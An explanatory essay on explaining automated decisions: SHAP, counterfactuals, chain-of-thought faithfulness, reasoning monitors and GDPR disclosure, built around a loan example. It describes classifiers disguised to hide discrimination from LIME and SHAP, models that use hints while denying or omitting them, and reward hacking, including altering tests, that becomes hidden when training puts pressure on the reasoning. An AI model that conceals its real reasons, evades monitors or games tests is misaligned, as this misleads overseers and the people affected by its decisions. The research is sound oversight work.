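Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has 5 years in the job and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives a score of 420. This applicant earns 2,000 euros less, which lowers the score by 10 points at 5 points per thousand euros. Having two fewer years in the job lowers it by 20, and the extra half of a missed payment lowers it by 30. Together these make up the 60-point difference between the average applicant's 420 and this applicant's 360. The order in which the inputs are switched from the average to the applicant's values doesn't matter, because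 the formula is a plain sum. For linear models with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's rule gives each input a contribution equal to its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

The order in which the inputs are switched does matter for the decision itself. The reference applicant is above the cut-off of 400. Switching only income (410) or only years (400) leaves the approval in place, but switching both (390) reverses it, as does switching only missed payments (390). Switching missed payments turns approval into refusal in four of the six possible orders, while income and years do so in one each. Missed payments therefore get two thirds of the responsibility, and income and years get a sixth each, although years counted for twice as much as income in the score.

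Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three desirable properties. The contributions add up to the model's output, missing inputs get no credit, and an input's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the input matters as much or more. The proof does not determine whom to compare the applicant with, and different comparisons can give different Shapley values.

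The average *approved* applicant might earn 46,000 euros, have 5 years in the job and have missed 0.1 payments, for a score of 474. Using this average as the comparison changes the explanation of the same refusal.

| Contribution to the score | Compared with the average applicant (420) | Compared with the average approved applicant (474) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −40 |
| Years in current job | −20 | −20 |
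| Missed payments | −30 | −54 |
| Total | −60 | −114 |

The missed payment ranks first in both cases, but income moves from last to second. A letter that gives the two main reasons would give the years as the second reason in one case and income in the other, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect with data from the American lender Lending Club. Their model predicted that a high-income borrower had a 28% risk of default, which they treated as a refusal. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seemed to contribute nothing. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, the three together accounted for 7 of the 23 percentage points of extra risk. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison deliberately, as part of the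 question. Miller found that explanations are contrastive, so an applicant who asks why others got the loan needs the comparison with accepted applicants.

A second choice is how to fill in the inputs that have not yet been switched. Merrick and Taly imagined a removal company whose model hires every man and ignores whether applicants can lift heavy things. In the invented data, all the good lifters are men. One version of SHAP fills in missing values using what usually goes with the known ones, and gave sex and lifting ability equal credit. Another version draws the missing values independently of the known ones, and gave all the credit to sex. Only the second version is faithful to this model, and the first would hide the model's bias. The drawback of the second version is that it can run the model on applicants who could not exist.

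The calculation is harder for models with many inputs, because the number of sets doubles with each input, reaching 65,536 with 16 inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) based its reference calculation for a 16-input version of German Credit on 1,024 of these sets, and notes that the result is only approximate. Sampling the comparison group also causes errors. Using 100 comparison cases to explain a forecast of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly estimated the contribution of the hour of the day at −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15.

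Doubts about Shapley values would remain even if they were calculated exactly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that the mathematics of dividing up winnings does not match what people want from an explanation, and advised against the method outside narrow settings. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave examples in which an input that is irrelevant to a prediction gets credit while a relevant one gets none. An input counts as relevant here if it appears in at least one minimal set of conditions that is enough to guarantee the prediction.

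### Attributions that ignore the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In the first, the researchers replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what the images show, so a useful method should produce very different maps for it than for the original network.

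Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed the test because their maps hardly changed even when every model parameter was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Other methods gave mixed results. Some of their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the network had lost most of what it had learned, although the numbers behind the picture had changed. It is therefore risky to judge an explanation by how sensible it looks.

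Passing the randomisation test shows that a method responds to the model, but not that it identifies the right causes. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps of a newer kind of image model changed substantially after randomisation. In the loan example, the test would replace the weights 5, 10 and −60 with random numbers, and an explanation that still pointed to the missed payment would be worthless.

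### Models built to mislead

Adebayo's tests assume an honest developer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked whether a dishonest one could hide discrimination. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they test the model on artificial records, which often look unlike those of real people. The researchers disguised classifiers that decided purely by race or, for German Credit, purely by gender.

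With the German Credit data, LIME ranked a harmless feature first instead of gender for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP's ranking moved away from gender for 85%. With datasets on reoffending and local crime rates, LIME never identified race as the main factor, and SHAP failed to do so in 84% and 100% of cases respectively. SHAP did somewhat better against a disguise that used two harmless features, but still missed race in about two thirds of cases or more.

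Disguising the classifier sometimes changed its decisions. The version meant to deceive SHAP agreed with the original gender-only classifier for only 80% of the German applicants, whereas the one meant to deceive LIME agreed every time. An auditor can also compare approval rates, as Krishnan recommends. This would expose a lender that approves every man and no woman, but subtler discrimination would be harder to catch. Researchers were still studying the problem six years later, when *SHLIME* (2025) proposed a technical defence against such attacks.

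*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping people's ages into bands, an ordinary step in preparing data, can lower age in SHAP's ranking of the factors behind a decision about the same person. A lender worried about age discrimination claims could therefore choose the bands that make age look least important, without having to disguise its model.

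### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 of them had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. Their measures included how many top features two methods shared and whether those features were in the same order.

Explanation methods often disagreed, and usually more so for more complex models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which has more features. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about images when both used large regions instead of single pixels, with a rank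 correlation of 0.90.

People had no good way to choose between the methods. In a separate study with 25 participants, some relied on how recent or rigorous a method's paper was, and others chose whichever explanation matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution at all. That figure comes from 14 people, so it only shows what was common in a small group. Choosing by intuition is particularly unhelpful to an auditor because it hides the cases in which the model does something unexpected.

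The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the loan formula, the gradient measures how much the score changes for a small change in each input, which gives 5 for income, 10 for years and −60 for missed payments. Another of the six methods multiplies the gradient by the input's value, giving 190, 30 and −60. SHAP gives −10, −20 and −30 against the average applicant. All of these numbers are correct, but income is the smallest factor by the first and third measures and by far the largest by the second. A lender that reports "the most important factor" therefore tells the applicant very little unless it also says what it measured.

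Later work confirms that explanation methods disagree. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three versions of SHAP ranked the same ten features highest for German Credit, while LIME's top ten included only six of them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the explanation methods agree more. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

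### The same data, a different model

Lenders retrain their models from time to time, and each training run includes random choices. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of features can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the lender retrains, and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

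If income and the ratio of debt to income carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next a model that relies mainly on the ratio, with equally good predictions. An explanation that ranks the two by importance must then change from one model to the other or be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

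They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values, which they report brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Closely related features then rank as tied. The average works well for describing what the data support, but it is less satisfactory for the applicant because it may not describe the particular model that refused them.

Studies of credit data have also found that the most important features keep fairly stable rankings. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit card defaults. The amount of credit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, but the order of features in the middle of the ranking varied between models. *CredWise* (2026) compared rankings for 2017 and 2018 and found the same top five features in both years, with a rank correlation of 0.996. Both studies ranked features over a whole population,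 which averages out differences between individuals. Their results therefore support a claim like "this model relies heavily on credit limits" much better than a claim about the second most important reason for one refusal.

### What an attribution cannot tell you

Applicants often want to know how the decision would change if they changed something. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods cannot in general show this.

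Two models that use only income could both give this applicant 360 points and average 420 across all applicants. With a single input, the Shapley value is the difference between those two numbers, so income gets −60 in both models. But near the applicant's income of 38,000 euros, the first model's score might rise with income while the second model's score falls before climbing steeply at higher incomes. The right advice to the applicant would then be opposite for the two models, even though the attribution is the same.

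The theorem covers any method that has two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input must get the same credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the real one. The theorem also requires the family of possible models to be flexible enough to bend in different places, as neural networks are.

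Suppose an adviser sees only the attribution and has to say whether more income would help the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the adviser's worst success rate among models where it helps, plus the worst among models where it doesn't, is at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, with 0.5 for each. This is because the attribution depends on how the model treats people far away from the applicant, so someone can always construct a model that combines any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution.

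A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

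The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the loan formula, where all the common methods recover the model's behaviour. A reader can still misunderstand the sign. The −20 for years in the job means that the applicant has fewer years than the average applicant, not that more years would count against the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly by changing the input, running the model again and seeing how the output changes. For ten features of a model whose output changes smoothly, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, without false alarms. Running a credit model that many times takes little computation. However, users must first decide what they want to know, which a general-purpose ranking doesn't require.

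### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the result of asking the model such a question. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a method of finding one in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Write x for the applicant's file, f for the model and y′ for the output the applicant wants. The method looks for an altered file x′ that minimises

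λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when the altered file misses the target, and the second is large when the altered file differs a lot from the real one. The computer solves this repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the result is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance d as the sum of the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies between people. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

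With a target of 400 points, the candidate changes for the loan are the same three as before: no missed payment (420 points), 8,000 euros more income (400) or four more years in the job (400).

Which of these is "closest" depends on the distance measure. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and time in the job by two years, the income change has a distance of 0.8 and the extra years a distance of 2. If incomes vary by only 3,000 euros and time in the job by five years, the extra years are closer. Wachter and colleagues measure variation by the median difference from the median, which is zero for missed payments if most applicants have never missed one. Calculating the distance would then mean dividing by zero, so the lender would have to choose another scale.

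The method can also produce impossible changes. Unless it is restricted to whole numbers, it might give one third of a missed payment, since that gives exactly 400 points. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier marks, entrance exam and race. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the method produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1 for race, some of the marks it produced were absurd. They got more realistic marks by adjusting the distance measure for the range of each input.

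With race restricted in this way, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white. A student can't act on that, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with a single run, which is an advantage over attributions. For example, they can enter an income of 46,000 euros and see whether the score reaches 400. Counterfactuals are therefore easy to make faithful, but the lender still chooses which one to reveal, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different ones. For this applicant, the missed payment should probably come first, because the record may be wrong and the applicant can dispute it now. If the record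 is right, the missed payment can't be undone, and the other two counterfactuals become more useful.

The applicant may not be able to act on those. An extra 8,000 euros is a pay rise of 21%, and many people could only get one by changing employer, which would reset the years in the current job to zero. With a new job at 46,000 euros, the score would be 200 + 230 + 0 − 60 = 370, another refusal. The applicant would need 52,000 euros. The statement "you would qualify with an income of 46,000 euros" is true of the model as long as nothing else changes, but in practice a rise in income often comes with other changes.

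Rudin also objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for a particular person, and the lender doesn't know which change is easiest. The lender could instead let applicants test their own plans. An applicant with an offer of 48,000 euros from another firm could enter the new salary before resigning and learn that the score would be 380. No calculator can guarantee the result of waiting four years, since the lender may well have retrained the model by then. The lender could promise to honour its answer for a fixed period, or at least mention that the rules may change.

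## Does a language model's written reasoning explain what it did?

A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, can generate an explanation of its own decision, but that explanation is just another output, and somebody still has to check whether it is true. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that takes in the whole application and outputs "approve" or "refuse". If the loan officer asks why it refused, the model will produce a fluent paragraph about the missed payment. Nobody has to calculate an attribution or search for a counterfactual to get this explanation, as they would with a scoring model that outputs only a number.

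Researchers often assume that a language model's written reasoning explains what it did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 papers that used chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or while it answers. It estimated that 244 of them treated this text as a way of making the model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 out of 42 did.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

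A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network processes all the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In a chain of thought, the model might write "income is modest, one missed payment, short time in the job" before it writes "refuse". Those words become part of the text it is continuing, so they can affect the decision. But the model also processes the application at every step, and the decision may depend on something in it that the reasoning leaves out.

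If the officer asks for reasons afterwards, the model adds a plausible justification to a text that already contains the word "refuse". The justification could not have affected the decision because it was written later. It may still be correct, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this. It is a post-hoc explanation, unusual in that the model being explained also wrote it.

Training also affects a model's reasoning differently from a justification written afterwards. Developers train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, which usually depends only on the final answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers,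 such as a plan to cheat. A justification written afterwards is an ordinary answer, so training has pushed the model to make it look helpful and harmless.

### The hint test

Nobody can check a paragraph against billions of parameters line by line. The hint test avoids the problem by planting a cause that the researcher already knows about. With the lender's model it would go like this:

1. Run an application and record the decision. Say the model approves it.
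2. Run it again with a cue added, such as "A senior underwriter thinks we should refuse this one."
3. Keep the case only if the decision changed to the one in the cue.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue and relies on it.

If the model now refuses and its reasoning discusses only the missed payment, the reasoning is misleading. The missed payment was in the file the first time too, so it can't explain the change.

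The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that study biased models with cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. The cues changed the answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions from two standard sets, MMLU and the harder GPQA. They added six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and leaked code from the program that would grade the answer. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning disclosed it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.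 Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so the omissions weren't just due to a lack of space. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

Young repeated the test with more explicit cues on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. In 10,276 cases a written cue changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the cue, but had little to do with model size.

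| Cue pointing to a wrong answer | Answers it changed | Share in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

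The two cues with the lowest rates are the most likely to appear in a loan file, which may well contain an earlier decision or a colleague's opinion.

These percentages depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Young's main judge was a language model that required the answer to depend on the cue. A second procedure accepted any answer whose reasoning contained certain phrases and passed the rest to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice Chen's figure, though the more explicit cues may account for part of the difference.

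Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the newest replication, covers thirty models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2026. Anthropic had written in its safety documentation that recent Claude models hardly used such cues, which would make the test useless. The replication found that these models still used them, though less often when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. OpenAI's newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues comparatively often and rarely mentioned them.

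All thirty models disclosed wrong cues more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference was an artefact, because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without the cue. Excluding the questions where this happened reduced the difference to 19 points. The remaining difference is a problem for auditors, because a cue that points to the right answer is also the least likely to attract their attention.

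Outside researchers can see only a summary of the reasoning from the newest Claude models and from all the GPT and Gemini models tested in the replication. A cue missing from the summary may therefore have been in the original reasoning. The replication also failed to reproduce Chen's figure for DeepSeek-R1, but came close when it used an older model as the judge. I would not rely on any single disclosure rate, though all of these studies found that models often leave out something that changed the answer.

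An applicant would probably see even less if the lender sent only the model's final answer, because the reasoning is more informative. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords about the cue, and found them in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

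Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's calculation is spread over a vast number of parts, so any readable account must leave most of it out. In their hint tests on three small models, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

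They also had the models write 128 chains of thought for each question. When the cue was the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for cues in metadata or visual markers.

Their distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the applicant much. The applicant gets only one letter, not sixteen, and if the underwriter's remark made the difference between approval and refusal, a letter that omits it doesn't answer the applicant's question.

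*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers an explanation of why such text can look sound. As a model writes, it repeatedly chooses which fact to mention next and how much to emphasize it, and a hidden cue can bias each choice. The underwriter's remark might lead the model to dwell on the missed payment and say little about the steady income. Every sentence would be true, and a loan officer checking the logic would find no mistake.

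Sometimes the reasoning hardly affects the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary to the answer, while models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depended on theirs more. The test probably understates how much the reasoning matters as a whole, because a sentence can seem unnecessary when another one repeats its content. The tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative and solving short mathematics problems, and a capable model may be able to do much of that without written reasoning.

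### Reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can show what the model is doing even if it isn't a full explanation. Monitorability is the degree to which someone can tell what the model is doing by reading that reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect it. For hard enough tasks, models have to write out their reasoning. They also tend to write it out when they don't need to, which is helpful, but this tendency could disappear.

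This second argument depends on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers. A result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token, which the network then reads. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn to write from human language, but accept that some relevant reasoning may still not appear in it.

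METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested the idea in August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave models a clue to math problems that the models had failed in all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues took work to use, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

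Among 21,272 responses with clues too complex to use without written steps, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Showing the steps or mentioning the clue was enough to pass, so a response would pass even if its reasoning showed the right numbers being multiplied but attributed them to a dream. That explanation would be false, but an investigator could still learn from the reasoning what happened.

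METR then had a second model guess from the reasoning alone whether a clue had played a part. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases where one had, and about 99% even for clues that the original models could use without writing anything. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that didn't use a clue. At these rates, if a model cheated in 10 out of 10,000 tasks, the second model would catch practically all 10 and raise about 380 false alarms. This is acceptable if a flag leads to a quick second check, but much less so if it leads to an accusation. METR had prompted the original models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

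The necessity argument is still in dispute, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows. It is also little reassurance about simple decisions, because a model can weigh three facts about a loan applicant, or be swayed by an underwriter's remark, without writing down any steps. The argument applies better to a model that has to reconcile two years of bank statements or plan and carry out a long task.

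### Training can spoil the evidence

Developers already use written reasoning to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. According to OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a simple monitor built on GPT-4o, an older model, was very effective at spotting this during the training of a leading reasoning model.

OpenAI's researchers found that penalising models whenever their reasoning mentions a shortcut can, under enough pressure, teach them to keep the intention out of their reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator thezvi concludes that developers should train a model on its results, and never on the signal they use to find out whether it is misbehaving.

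Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures on what happens when a developer breaks this rule. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

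Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features that go with them, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. The run was small, and nearly two thirds of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end.

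The lender could easily spoil its own evidence in the same way. If it penalised its model for mentioning an applicant's postcode, the model might stop mentioning postcodes but keep using them.

Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show users a model's full reasoning, but decided to take no position. Users could report problems they found, but a developer worried about its reputation would be tempted to train the reasoning to look safe. That temptation grows as more people read the reasoning as an explanation.

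Pressure to write less has a similar effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate how complete and readable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then tried to repair the damage with a reward that, leaving aside an adjustment for length, is

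log p(answer | question, its own reasoning) − log average p(answer | question, each sampled reasoning)

The average covers several chains of thought that the model wrote for the same question. Suppose the lender's model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning that preceded it, and 0.5 on average over all the samples. The reward is then ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the refusal were equally likely regardless of the reasoning, the reward would be zero. The method therefore favours reasoning from which a reader can predict the answer. The calculation doesn't use a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't train the model to evade one. A second term discourages the model from changing which answer a given piece of reasoning leads to, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

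This recovered 56% of the lost quality while keeping 80% of the savings in length. In a harder test, Anwar and colleagues started with a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and evade a monitor. The monitor initially caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair it caught 37.4%, still less than half, and falsely flagged 3.9% of honest solutions.

New model designs may remove some of the written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If a model can pass results back through its own layers, it no longer has to write them down, and the necessity argument weakens. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that generates text by a different process,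 diffusion, was about as easy to monitor as its conventional counterpart, even though it wrote less reasoning.

### Checking from the inside

A more direct way to test a model's account of itself is to look at the calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using a simplified copy of the network whose parts are easier to interpret.

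They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that the last digit was 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives the right answer, but the model had not used it. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add separately, from having to produce correct sums.

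The same method can check a chain of thought. In another example, the researchers gave the model a calculation it could not compute internally, along with the answer a user claimed to have found. The trace showed that the model had worked backward from the user's answer, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to it, although the written steps looked like ordinary forward reasoning. A hint test could have shown that the user's answer mattered, but not how the model had used it to produce the steps.

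Other techniques cover more cases in less detail. Zaman and Srivastava use the *logit lens*, which translates the numbers in a network's intermediate layers into words, to look for signs of a cue that the written reasoning never mentions. They also find that the reasoning can transmit the cue's influence without mentioning the cue. In the loan example, this would be like removing the underwriter's remark from the application, attaching the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the remark, and finding that the model still refuses the loan.

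None of this is ready for routine use on decisions about people. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The simplified copy doesn't reproduce everything the original does, and the method doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on. Tracing even a short prompt takes an expert hours, and a loan file may run to dozens of pages. Korbak and colleagues expect that building reliable tools of this kind to supervise AI agents will take further breakthroughs.

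For now, an officer who suspects that the underwriter's remark decided the case will learn more from deleting the remark and running the application again than from asking the model. One run isn't enough, because a language model's output can vary between runs.

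## What must be disclosed, and what explanation is a person owed?

A loan officer can delete a remark from the file and run the application again. Applicants, journalists and other companies thinking of buying the model can't, so they depend on what organisations publish and on what the law entitles them to ask for.

### Notices, cards and registers

The shortest disclosure is a notice that AI is in use, such as a line at the top of a chat window. Developers describe the model itself in a *model card*, a format that researchers, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. In a few pages, it covers what the model is for, how its developers tested it, how well it works for different groups of people and where it is likely to fail. *System cards* cover a whole product, including its safeguards and safety test results, and can run to hundreds of pages for leading language models. Instructions for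 use are for the organisation that will run the system. If the lender had bought its scoring model, it could learn from the instructions that the supplier had tested the model only on people with salaried jobs.

Public registers collect descriptions of many systems. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a template on what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it, and the government publishes the records online. Since 2024, central government departments have had to do this for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The requirement doesn't apply to private lenders. The records describe tools, not individual results, so someone waiting for a benefit payment might learn from the register that software ranks claims by risk, but not why their own claim ranked high.

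### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people get and use it. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers collected the information on the other six themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

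The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Without IBM, the average would be about 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A lender comparing two language models by their test scores therefore can't rule out that one was trained on the answers.

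The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the three figures aren't strictly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 came from allowing companies to submit information they had never published before. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added four companies, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they also made several indicators harder to satisfy. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

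The index also gives every disclosure the same weight. A company earns one point for reporting how much water it used in training and one point for publishing a log of changes to the model. The log would be far more useful to the lender, because an unannounced update could change its lending decisions.

### The ten-euro phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles people to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that affect them, and about the significance and expected consequences of those decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. As *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out, the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in Recital 71. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves.

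The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that it didn't have to disclose anything more because the rest was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it gave her indicated very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

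An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the agency disclosed nothing further. The Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

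The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their point of view, and the Court reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

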